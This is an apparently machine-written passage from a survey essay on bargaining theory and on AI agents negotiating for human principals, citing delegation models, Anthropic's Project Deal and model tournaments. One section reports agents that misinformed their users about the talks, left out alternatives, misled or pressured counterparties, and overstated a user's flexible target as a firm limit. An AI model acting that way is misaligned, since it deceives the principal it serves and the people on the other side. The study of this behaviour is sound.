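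The argument against a fixed price is that it shuts some buyers out of worthwhile deals, as it does the student with the $70 limit. This is more likely to happen to people with small incomes, so equal prices can exclude the people for whom a discount would matter most. Shops partly solve this with student discounts, which resemble the second row of the table on tailored prices. But a rich buyer may have a low limit because they don't much want a bicycle, and a poor buyer may have a high one because they need it to get to work. An agent that charges each person according to willingness to pay will give the rich buyer a discount and charge the poor buyer more.

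Treating buyers equally also doesn't determine how the surplus is divided between buyers and the seller. At her best posted price, the bicycle's seller gets, on average, twice as much of the surplus as the buyer.

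## Telling an agent to be tougher than its principal

A buyer who would pay more than $70 for a bicycle can tell their agent to refuse any price above $70. The agent will then turn down some deals that the buyer would have accepted. Economists call this strategic delegation, and it can get a principal a better price even when the agents themselves bargain fairly.

### Choosing what the agent wants

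Suppose the two agents always split the surplus equally, and each takes its principal's limit from its instructions. With the true limits, $60 for the seller and $100 for the buyer, the price is $80. If the seller tells her agent that her floor is $80, the agents split a surplus of $20 and the price is $90, so she gains $30 instead of $20. Each dollar she adds to the floor raises the price by 50 cents, until the floor passes the buyer's ceiling and there is no sale.

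Hadfield and Koh describe such a situation as a "preference selection game", in which people first choose their AI agents' preferences and the agents then bargain over the surplus. Research on delegation often finds that a principal wants an agent who is less desperate to agree than the principal is. A human agent already has preferences, and a principal can change them only a little, for example through a commission. A principal can in theory give an AI agent any preferences, and Hadfield and Koh warn that this freedom could start a race to the bottom that destroys surplus. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) makes a similar point about the choice of model, prompt, tools and training, because an agent's performance depends on which agents other people have chosen.

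Hadfield and Koh sketch their game without solving it, and the result depends on which preferences people can change. Suppose they can change the limits. A seller who expects the buyer to be honest does best with a floor just below his ceiling, such as $99. A buyer who reasons the same way sets a ceiling of $61. If both do this, the agents deadlock, as two firm agents do. If each side can predict the other's number, a floor and a ceiling of $80 form an equilibrium, because neither side gains by changing its number alone. The same is true at $92. The agents' even split no longer matters, because there is nothing to split when the limits match.

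People might instead be able to change only how patient their agents are. In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, a seller who moves first gets $81.05 if both discount factors are 0.9. If she gives her agent a factor of 0.99 and the buyer's agent knows it, the price rises to $96.70. If the buyer then does the same, the price falls to $80.10. The agents agree at once in all three cases, so no value is lost to delay. Unlike exaggerated limits, exaggerated patience does not rule out good deals, provided that each agent knows how patient the other is. If they don't know, each has a reason to hold out to see what the other will do.

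### When the other side cannot see the instructions

The main objection to strategic delegation is that an agent's instructions are usually private in practice. If a seller would accept $60 but secretly tells her agent to refuse anything below $85, a buyer who makes a single offer and expects her floor to be $60 will still offer $61. Her agent will refuse it, so the secret floor only loses her the sale.

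Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, examined whether a hidden contract with an agent can work as a commitment. It can't add new equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of managing the agent and that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz considers these conditions unusual. When they fail, terms included only to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent in its dealings with others. For example, a customer who has never read a salesman's contract may know that salesmen in that trade earn nothing on discounted sales. Similarly, a supplier who can't read a company's prompt may know that the company's software blocks any price above a certain benchmark.

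Even under Katz's conditions, a hidden floor can support a high price if the buyer already expects one. If he believes the floor is $85, he offers $85, and the seller has no reason to lower the floor because no lower offer ever arrives. If he believes it is $60, he offers $61, and she has no reason to raise it. A principal can't change the other side's belief with one secret prompt. The seller could not credibly threaten to refuse $61 in person, since she would rather have the dollar, but an agent with fixed instructions would carry out the threat. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* extends the analysis to games in which both players can sign hidden contracts, and finds that such contracts can also support cooperation.

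Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe situations in which a principal gains from hidden delegation even though she could have played the game herself. The benefit depends on whether the agent receives incentives or direct instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. A small chance of discovery can be enough. When the buyer offers $61, a flexible agent earns the seller $1. An agent with a floor of $99 earns her $39 if the buyer finds out and nothing if he doesn't. The tough agent is therefore the better choice if the chance of discovery exceeds 2.6%, and one that sometimes leaks its instructions could be worth more than one that keeps them secret.

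Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that hidden delegation reduced the responder's share in a laboratory ultimatum game, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. People also offered less when ChatGPT was deciding on someone's behalf. Proposers got more when they used a delegate, even though the delegate gave them no extra power to commit.

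A principal who can take over at any time also loses part of the benefit. In the model in *Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina 2021), the other side makes all the offers. In every round, the principal either negotiates in person or leaves the decision to an agent who knows the costs of a deal better but has somewhat different interests. The agent can improve the terms only at the start of the talks. The principal would do better still by promising never to step in. When the talks involve delay, bringing the agent's interests closer to the principal's increases the other side's payoff, so the most closely aligned agent isn't always the best one to send.

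### Fair agents do not make principals honest

A principal can also gain from reporting a false limit that the other side never sees or guesses, if the agents' trading rule depends on it. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed the standard case in 1983. Each side's true limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and neither side knows the other's. Each principal privately reports a limit to an agent. If the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's, the agents trade at the midpoint of the two reports. When both principals are honest, every worthwhile deal takes place and the surplus averages $16.67.

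Suppose a buyer with limit v faces an honest seller. If he reports r, the seller's limit is below r with probability r and averages r/2 in those cases, so the average price is 3r/4 and his expected gain is r(v − 3r/4). Reporting honestly gives him v²/4. The best report is 2v/3, which gives him v²/3, a third more. He loses some deals by understating his limit, but they are the ones that would have gained him the least.

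The seller has the same reason to overstate her limit. In the linear equilibrium, where each allows for the other's exaggeration, the buyer reports 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with limit c reports 2c/3 + 1/4. Her reports are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, so if he reports r, a sale occurs with probability 3(r − 1/4)/2, at an average price of 3r/4 + 1/16. His expected gain is that probability times v − 3r/4 − 1/16. This product is largest when 3r/2 = v + 1/8, which gives r = 2v/3 + 1/12. The same calculation with the roles reversed gives the seller's report.

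A sale takes place if 2v/3 + 1/12 is at least 2c/3 + 1/4, that is, if v − c is at least 1/4. If the buyer's limit is $100 and the seller's is $60, they report $75 and $65, and the bicycle sells for $70. A student with a limit of $70 reports $55, which is below the seller's $65, and doesn't get the bicycle. All deals worth less than $25 fail in this way, and they make up 44% of worthwhile deals. Because these deals are the least valuable, the two sides still gain 9/64 on average out of a possible 1/6, which is the most that Myerson and Satterthwaite's result allows.

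| What the principals report | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | $8.33 | $8.33 | $16.67 |
| Buyer exaggerates, seller is honest | $11.11 | $3.70 | $14.81 |
| Both exaggerate, each expecting the other to be honest | $4.17 | $4.17 | $8.33 |
| Both exaggerate as in the linear equilibrium | $7.03 | $7.03 | $14.06 |

If principals know what they face, they therefore stop exaggerating well before they rule out every deal. The worst result comes when two principals each think that only they are exaggerating. Only deals worth at least $50 then succeed, and half of the surplus is lost. People writing instructions for the first time, without knowing what others write, may be closer to the third row than to the fourth.

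The linear equilibrium is also one of many. Suppose everyone expects reports of exactly $50. Buyers with limits above $50 and sellers with limits below it then do best to report $50, and everyone else stays out. The agents still split every reported surplus fairly, but the effect is the same as a posted price of $50, and the average total falls to $12.50.

### Loyal agents and capped agents

The agents in this example are fair but not loyal. A loyal agent would use the true limit to get its principal the best deal it could. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) shows that an agent's loyalty determines whether its principal should be honest with it. Dube defines the agent's within-range regret as the best payoff that any report could have produced minus the payoff from an honest report, and proves that this equals the most a principal can gain by lying to the agent. For a buyer with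 a $90 limit who faces an honest seller, the regret is $27 minus $20.25, or $6.75. Honesty is optimal only if the regret is zero, meaning the agent already makes the best move it can for its principal.

Principals could therefore safely reveal their true limits to loyal agents, but the agents would exaggerate those limits themselves and lose the same deals. More generally, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) prove in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that even when every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and plays perfectly, the only equilibrium of a game can leave the principals arbitrarily far below the best result they could have achieved together.

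A designer might respond by limiting what agents may do. Dube proves that honesty is no longer optimal if a limit stops an honest report from leading to the principal's best available move but lets some other report lead to it. The principal then does better by reporting falsely.

In July 2026 Dube tested this on 25 commercial models from five providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Each model bid for a client in an auction in which the winner pays their own bid, against one rival whose bid was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. The best bid is half of what the item is worth to the client. Without telling the models, Dube reduced the part of every bid above 40 by 60%. If the item is worth 200 and the agent makes the best bid of 100, the reduction lowers it to 64, and the client's average gain falls from 33.3 to 29.0. If the client instead claims a value of 380, the agent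 bids 190, which the reduction lowers to 100.

Clients gained from inflated reports with all 25 models, including the 17 that made the textbook bid for every value they were given. Skilled bidding did not remove the incentive to lie, because the cap was applied after the models had chosen their bids. When five models instead picked from a short menu of permitted bids, four chose the best one for an honest client, who then had no reason to lie. The fifth, GPT-4o, bid too high. A hard maximum of 40 also made honesty optimal, but it reduced clients' gain by an average of 16.2 units.

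Dube invented the cap, so the test doesn't show how the models' own safety training affects honesty. Dube leaves bargaining as an open problem, but the same logic should apply there. If a marketplace lets sellers' agents demand whatever they like and then trims every demand it considers greedy, sellers will report higher floors.

### What tough instructions achieved in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best test so far of whether people gain by asking for a tough agent, because the goods and the money were real. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's answers became their agent's system prompt. Everyone had $100 to spend, and nobody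 could intervene once trading began.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants later exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus markets, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

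Some participants had asked for a friendly agent, and others had told theirs to negotiate hard and open with a very low offer. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

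This is weaker evidence against strategic delegation than it seems. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive ones may have differed in other ways, such as what they owned. The adjustment also removes the effect that the theory predicts. In the preference selection game, a seller gains by giving her agent a higher number, and a higher asking price is that kind of number. Aggressive sellers may have got $6 more because they asked for more or because their things were better, and the data can't separate the two. Project Deal does suggest that a tough manner adds little once the numbers are fixed.

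The sample was also small. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval in which aggressive buyers paid between about $3.30 less and $4.50 more. The average price was $20.05, so the study could have missed a sizeable benefit from aggression.

The choice of model had clearer effects, and Anthropic had assigned the models at random. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus represented the seller, and for $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates cover only completed sales, so they may overstate Opus's bargaining skill if Opus was better at finding promising partners.

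### Experiments in which the prompt mattered

In the negotiation competition of Vaccaro and colleagues, the style of the prompt changed the results. A language model rated each prompt for dominance and for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached deals more often but got less from each one, and the reverse was true of dominant agents. In the rental and job negotiations, which covered several issues, warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals.

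A tougher agent earns more only if its better terms make up for the deals it loses. An agent that gets 60% of the surplus but closes 70% of its negotiations earns 42% of the possible surplus, while one that gets half and closes 90% earns 45%. Counting only completed deals therefore overstates how well a tough agent does.

A third experiment gave every principal the same goal. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write prompts for agents negotiating the sale of a used Toyota, one for the buyer and one for the seller. The seller could instead trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. Participants could test their prompts as often as they liked and earned more if their agents captured more of the $4,000 difference. Many negotiations ended in an even split, and many others left one side with no gain. Participants' personal characteristics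 explained about 17% of the variation in results, while the content of their prompts, represented numerically, explained 63%. Using better models made little difference.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) also reports that results varied at least as much between agents as between people who negotiated for themselves. A person's gender and personality helped predict how well their agent did, although the agent had no information about either. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those among people. The paper calls the ability to make an agent pursue one's goals "machine fluency".

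An agent may also become tougher than its principal without being told to. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could also consult their user during the negotiation. The study covered 11,200 runs with eight models and seven games, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. They generally opened with more extreme offers and conceded in smaller steps. The gain was 36% in a simple sale and 26% when dividing $100, but it was not significant in two games where the sides could trade several goods.

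Pan and colleagues also found that agents presented a flexible wish as a fixed limit in 2.9% of runs without a user and 17.4% of runs with one. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Such claims had almost no relation to payouts, so the principal risked a deadlock they hadn't asked for and gained little.

Agents with a user present were also less honest. In 13% of runs they misinformed the user about the state of the talks or left out an important alternative, and they misled or wrongly pressured the other side about twice as often as agents without a user. When the user only gave replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared but much of the bad behaviour remained, so the higher payouts came from what the user contributed, not from the dishonesty. The agent that improved most was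 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so some of the gain may reflect advice from the more capable model playing the user, and real users may help less.

### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree mostly because they differed in what each side could learn and how carefully people had written their prompts. The car-sale participants wrote strategies for both roles and refined them in simulations, so they had a good idea of the other side's position. A stronger model has little to add when the principal has already worked out the range of possible prices. A better model had more to contribute in Project Deal, where a short interview gave the agent a few prices and a style, and the agent had to find partners, judge what they might pay and decide when to concede.

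The alternatives matter too. A dominant agent in the competition faced one opponent at a time and gained nothing without a deal. In Project Deal, an agent that met an unreasonable demand could look for something else among more than 500 items. The seller of a lab-grown ruby got $65 with Opus as the selling agent because several buyers bid the price up, and an instruction to be tough could not have produced those competing bids.

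Models also differ in how closely they follow a prompt. Vaccaro and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, partly because it followed instructions more faithfully than the other OpenAI models they tried. This probably made the effects of style easier to see. Claude responded weakly to aggressive instructions in Project Deal, but it did follow other instructions. When one participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy, it kept up the act throughout. Adopting a tone may be easier for a model than turning "negotiate hard" into good decisions about when to refuse.

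None of these experiments had principals repeatedly adjust their limits in response to each other's, so none tests the race that Hadfield and Koh describe. The competition came closest, since participants refined their prompts after feedback from a preliminary round, but one round is too few to show where a race would end.

### Unequal agents

People who differ in money, skill or attention will have agents of different quality. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated a consumer market in which both buyers and sellers used AI agents. Sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit, according to Stanford HAI. In Project Deal, a buyer represented by Haiku paid more than one represented by Opus, by about 12% of the average price. Losses of this size are small on a $20 item but would matter on rent or a salary.

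The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals made by Opus and Haiku almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. They were comparing whole bundles of different goods, so a few dollars per item would have been easy to miss. An ordinary customer would find the difference even harder to notice, because they would see only one agent's deal.

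Inequality of this kind gives people a reason to pay for stronger agents, much as the preference selection game gives them a reason to exaggerate. But the advantage mostly cancels out when both sides upgrade. Anthropic estimates that switching from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68 when the seller does it and lowers it by $2.45 when the buyer does, so the price rises by only 23 cents if both switch. If the upgrade costs each side a dollar per sale, both are likely to be worse off on price than if neither had upgraded, but each would lose more by being the only one still using Haiku. Both sides gain from stronger agents only if those agents also find deals that weaker ones would miss.

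Giving everyone the same model wouldn't remove the inequality either. In the car sale, people with identical goals got very different results because they wrote different prompts. In the user-presence study, only one side had a user to consult, so in the games over a single price, that side gained largely at the other's expense. A company can pay staff to supervise its agents and improve their instructions over thousands of negotiations, while someone renting a flat may use an agent only once in several years.

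The companies that sell agents may also profit from the differences between them. Hadfield and Koh point out that one type of agent might do especially well against another, so its value to a buyer depends on which agents others have bought. A vendor could sell a landlord an agent that is good at beating the one it sells to tenants. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a vendor supplies competing firms with agents that keep prices high without the firms having to agree among themselves.

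## How general-purpose language models bargain

A model's bargaining reflects habits from its general training as well as its principal's instructions. Researchers measure these habits by having different models negotiate from the same prompt. The habits vary widely between models and change with new releases, so each result applies to the version tested.

### A tournament of five models

Bergemann and colleagues published the results of their tournament in April 2026. The tournament used five models from 2025, which newer versions have since replaced: o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model bargained as buyer and as seller against all five, including a copy of itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.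 Neither agent knew the other's reservation price. The seller posted an asking price, the buyer answered with an offer, and they took turns after that.

The results below are for the 400 items where some price suited both sides. The surplus shares cover completed deals only.

| Model | Share as seller | Deal rate as seller | Share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.0% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 98.0% |
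| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 95.2% | 34.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 94.9% | 24.3% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.6% | about 92% | 35.1% | about 94% |

Sellers had the advantage of naming the first price, but some models used it much better than others. The seller got 51.5% of the surplus when two copies of DeepSeek-V3 bargained with each other, and 67.7% when two copies of o3 did.

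Tough bargainers often get better terms but lose more deals, as the dominant agents did in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition. However, o3 had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate, whether it was buying or selling.

### Anchoring is not commitment

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its reservation price on average, while the other four models opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. For the bicycle, whose seller would accept as little as $60, o3's opening price would be about $182. A buyer whose limit is $100 would reject that price as an ultimatum. But o3 conceded faster than any other seller, giving up an average of 55% of the remaining gap between its offer and its reservation price in each round. At that rate, its price would fall from $182 to $115 and then to $85, which is within the buyer's limit.

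An anchor and a commitment can both start from the same large demand. An anchor works by changing the other side's idea of a reasonable price, so it can still work after the bargainer retreats from it, whereas a commitment fails as soon as the bargainer gives way.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested anchoring by changing only the seller's first price for a camera. When that price was $520 instead of $550, three older Gemini models paid $5 to $15 less on average. Each extra dollar in the opening price therefore added roughly 20 to 50 cents to the final price, even though the seller had come down a long way by then.

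As a seller, o3 got a larger average share of the surplus by bargaining than it could have expected from an ultimatum. In the cases Bergemann and colleagues generated where a deal was possible, the buyer's limit was equally likely to be anywhere between the seller's limit and some maximum. If the seller makes a single offer at a fraction x of the way up that range, and the buyer accepts any price within their limit, the seller's average share of the surplus is x ln(1/x), counting refusals as zero. This is never more than about 37%. On the same measure, o3 averaged 73.6% as a seller, and even DeepSeek-V3, the weakest seller, averaged 45.7%.

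This is consistent with Riley and Zeckhauser's proof that haggling can't beat the best posted price, because the proof assumes buyers who foresee the seller's concessions and wait for them. The tournament's buyers often agreed to prices near their own limits. A seller can charge such buyers different prices. For example, o3 got 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% from a copy of itself. A seller has little reason to give up haggling for an ultimatum while buyers' agents bargain like this, though that could change if they learn to wait.

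The prompt advised all five models to open aggressively, which may explain why they all bargained in broadly this style, but not why they differed.

### The buyer that conceded fastest

Gemini 2.5 Flash got the smallest share of the surplus of any buyer, and it also had the lowest deal rate despite conceding readily. In each round it gave up 67% of the remaining gap between its offer and its limit, compared with 47% for o3. Its negotiations were also the shortest, averaging 5.72 rounds. Against o3 it kept only 11.6% of the surplus, which for the bicycle means paying $95.

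Bergemann and colleagues explain the small share by noting that a buyer that concedes quickly reveals how much it is willing to pay. The lost deals probably come from the same habit combined with impatience. A buyer that gives up 67% of its remaining room with each concession has used 96% of its original room after three. If the seller's price is still too high, the buyer has almost nothing left to offer and may leave just before the seller would have lowered it. This explanation of the lost deals is a guess, since five models are too few to separate the effect of quick concessions from that of Gemini 2.5 Flash's other traits. As a seller, the same model did about as well as GPT-4.1.

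In the 200 cases where no price suited both sides, the models nearly always walked away, as they should. The exceptions were mostly sellers facing o3. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, whereas o3 never sold at a loss. So an aggressive buyer can get a weaker agent to accept a loss, as well as win more of the surplus when there is one.

### People, language models and Bayesian agents

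*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI negotiators with people in a trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. A player who valued blue chips at 20 cents could therefore gain by trading them for green chips with a player who valued blue chips at 90 cents. Each player could propose three trades, and the other two could accept or refuse.

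The researchers had 216 people play in groups of three for real money, then repeated the same games with two language models from May 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that assigns probabilities to what the other players' chips might be worth to them, updates these probabilities each time a player accepts or refuses a trade, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

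The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the largest total gain possible, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45% across the versions of the game.

GPT-4o's result was close to people's, but it bargained differently. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, which looked fair but was refused quite often. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Other copies of the same model readily accepted, but these early trades used up chips that the proposer later needed for better trades. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused.

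Aggressive proposals worked for the Bayesian agents because a refusal did them little harm. Each agent had further turns and learned something about the others' values from the refusal. The agents also accepted any trade that gained them money, so they never refused a profitable offer out of resentment. This strategy is very different from issuing ultimatums, where the first refusal ends the talks.

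Qian and colleagues never mixed people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same game, so their percentages measure the total gain of each kind of group, not how much an aggressive agent could take from a person or a language model. People might refuse a greedy proposal because it insulted them, even if accepting it would gain them a few cents, and the Bayesian agents do not plan for that.

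### Prices that ignore bargaining power

A skilled negotiator asks for more when the other side is short of time or has no good alternative. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether four small OpenAI models do this in the sale of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. In an earlier experiment with the same limits, people typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Each model negotiated against itself 100 times. The typical price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Sellers often revealed the lowest price they would accept early in the negotiation, despite instructions not to.

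Shah and colleagues then varied how strong each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed a deal. With a description of the house in the prompt, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer had the advantage. The o4-mini agents' median was lower when the seller had the advantage ($226,300) than when the buyer did ($235,000), the opposite of what bargaining power should produce. When the researchers removed the description, both o4-mini medians became $225,000, so the wording of the prompt evidently affected prices more than bargaining power did.

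This kind of rigidity differs from commitment, because a committed agent refuses to move, while these agents moved readily and still ended up at much the same price. The study's own rigidity index is close to 1 when a bargainer makes its concessions in one short burst and close to 0 when it concedes steadily. People scored 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers. All four models scored lower than people as buyers, with GPT-4.1-mini at 0.008. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than people, at 0.74, yet it still sold at its lowest acceptable price.

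The paper concludes that better models do not negotiate better. This conclusion is too broad for its evidence, which comes from small models, and bigger models differed widely in the tournament.

### Shopping agents that pay too much or never leave

Zhu and colleagues had nine models negotiate over real electronics, cars and homes in a simulated consumer market. The models included o3, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, two DeepSeek models and older systems such as GPT-3.5. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

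Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. Typically the seller asked about the budget, the buyer revealed it despite instructions not to, and the seller then raised the price towards it. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid this way.

Large budgets also made buyers settle early. Once the price was within budget, they tended to accept it, even though they were instructed to get the lowest price possible. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of this gap probably arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. Still, a principal who gives such an agent a lower budget may get a better price because the agent bargains for longer.

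Zhu and colleagues also report what they call deadlocks, in which the agents talked for 30 rounds without agreeing or leaving. These happened mostly when weaker models, especially Qwen2.5-7B, had a low budget. Buyers kept asking for discounts after the seller had named a minimum. At the lowest budget, no price could have suited both sides, so the mistake was failing to leave. Two committed agents deadlock for almost the opposite reason, because they refuse deals that would benefit them both.

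In Zhu and colleagues' study, o3 kept prices closest to retail as a seller, but its deal rate was below average at every budget level. In the tournament, it had the highest deal rate of any seller. The goods, opponents and instructions all differed. Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave little strategic advice, while the tournament prompt recommended gradual concessions. The willingness to concede that made o3 successful in the tournament may therefore have come partly from its prompt, and a principal should not count on it under other instructions.

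### Compared with the theoretical equilibrium

Liang and Xu's supply-chain study, from July 2026, compares agents with perfectly rational bargainers. A seller who can make a product for 30 per unit negotiates with a retailer who can sell it for 60. Only the retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and the prompt gives both agents each side's discount factor.

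In equilibrium, the two sides agree after 1.25 rounds on average. A seller who moves first offers a contract that only a high-demand retailer accepts, and a low-demand retailer immediately makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts. The AI sellers' opening offers averaged 60.5 units, close to the midpoint between the two demand levels, so the sellers learned less from the reply. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average but still agreed in 98.9% of negotiations. They achieved 95.4% of the largest possible surplus before discounting for delay and 66.2% after, compared with 96.4% after discounting in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat the discounted result as a stress test, since a round between AI agents takes only seconds.

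Unlike the agents in the house sale, these ones responded to bargaining power, but too weakly:

| More patient side | Retailer's share in equilibrium | Retailer's share with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | about 13% | 40.2% |
| Retailer | about 91% | 70.9% |

The retailer's share changed by about 31 percentage points, compared with 78 in equilibrium. All nine models kept the split closer to the middle than it would be in equilibrium. They may have responded more than the house-sale agents because the prompt gave patience as a number in a payoff formula, or because most of them were newer and stronger.

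A principal can also misstate that number. In a further test, Liang and Xu assumed that the seller's true discount factor was 0.7. Seven of the nine models earned the seller more when the prompt said 0.9, in line with the theory that a principal gains from sending a more patient agent. But when the retailer's true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better on average with a prompt that made the retailer seem less patient.

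Models from different companies also differed in bargaining style. When each model negotiated with itself, the buyer got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu then paired the companies' strongest models, all from late 2025, with each other. Gemini 3 Pro typically claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offer and ended with 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. GPT-5.2 reasoned more in terms of fair splits and got 54.7% as a buyer and 43.3% as a seller. Qwen3-Max got only 27.3% as a seller. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in a deal, so Gemini 3 Pro's high opening demands also served as anchors.

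### Opening demands, concessions and walking away

Three measures help to distinguish a hard bargainer from a committed one: how much it demands at first, how readily it concedes, and how readily it walks away. A high opening demand is weak evidence of commitment, because the bargainer can drop it later without penalty. An agent shows commitment when it makes almost no concessions and walks away even though a deal would benefit its principal.

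*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) covers the most recent models to undergo detailed tests of this kind. Thirteen models each negotiated 1,800 times with a computer program whose price limit, urgency and temperament the researchers controlled. Every model faced the same cases, and in a third of them no deal was possible. The researchers also tested simple programs that gave up a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer.

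| Bargainer | Deal rate | Surplus share in completed deals |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 52.2% | 36.3% |
| Program conceding 30% per offer | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| Program conceding 1% per offer | 92.2% | 29.6% |

The models ranged from those that opened with high demands to those that soon accepted what the program offered. Each kept the same style whatever kind of counterpart it faced, so a principal who chooses a model is also choosing a bargaining style.

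Zhang and colleagues distinguish models that anchor and then hold from models that anchor and then give way. Even the models that hold concede a little. In the tournament, the slowest to concede, Gemini 2.5 Pro as a seller, gave up 43% of its remaining margin per round. That figure slightly overstates its flexibility because it covers only talks that ended in a deal. All 13 models tested also captured less of the surplus, by one to six percentage points, when the program's messages reflected its temperament. The researchers attribute this to friendly messages making the models concede too much and pressure making them bargain badly. A model that concedes more in response to friendly messages is a poor choice for a principal who wants an agent to hold a price.

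The near-immovable program closed fewer deals and ended with less surplus than the one that conceded 30%. This is weak evidence against commitment in general, because the researchers had programmed how the counterpart reacted to concessions.

Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals, and almost none agreed to a deal when no price suited both sides. So these models rarely walked away from a possible deal, as a committed bargainer sometimes would. GPT-4o-mini missed almost half of the possible deals, probably because it played poorly and not because it was holding out, since it recovered little of the loss even when the researchers told it the program's true limit and temperament.

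The same model can also be strong on one of the three measures and weak on another. GLM-5.1 opened high and won the largest share in completed deals, yet it sometimes went past its own limit when no deal was possible. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly but respected its limit. Among buyers in the tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest but also left without a deal most often.

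## What training for profit does to a negotiator

A company that dislikes a model's bargaining habits can change them by training the model further. Price negotiation is well suited to such training because a program can calculate the profit from each deal. Several research groups trained negotiators for profit in 2026, mostly starting from small models that anyone can download. Training usually made the models demand more, but some then reached more deals than before, while others reached fewer.

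### Paying a model for its share

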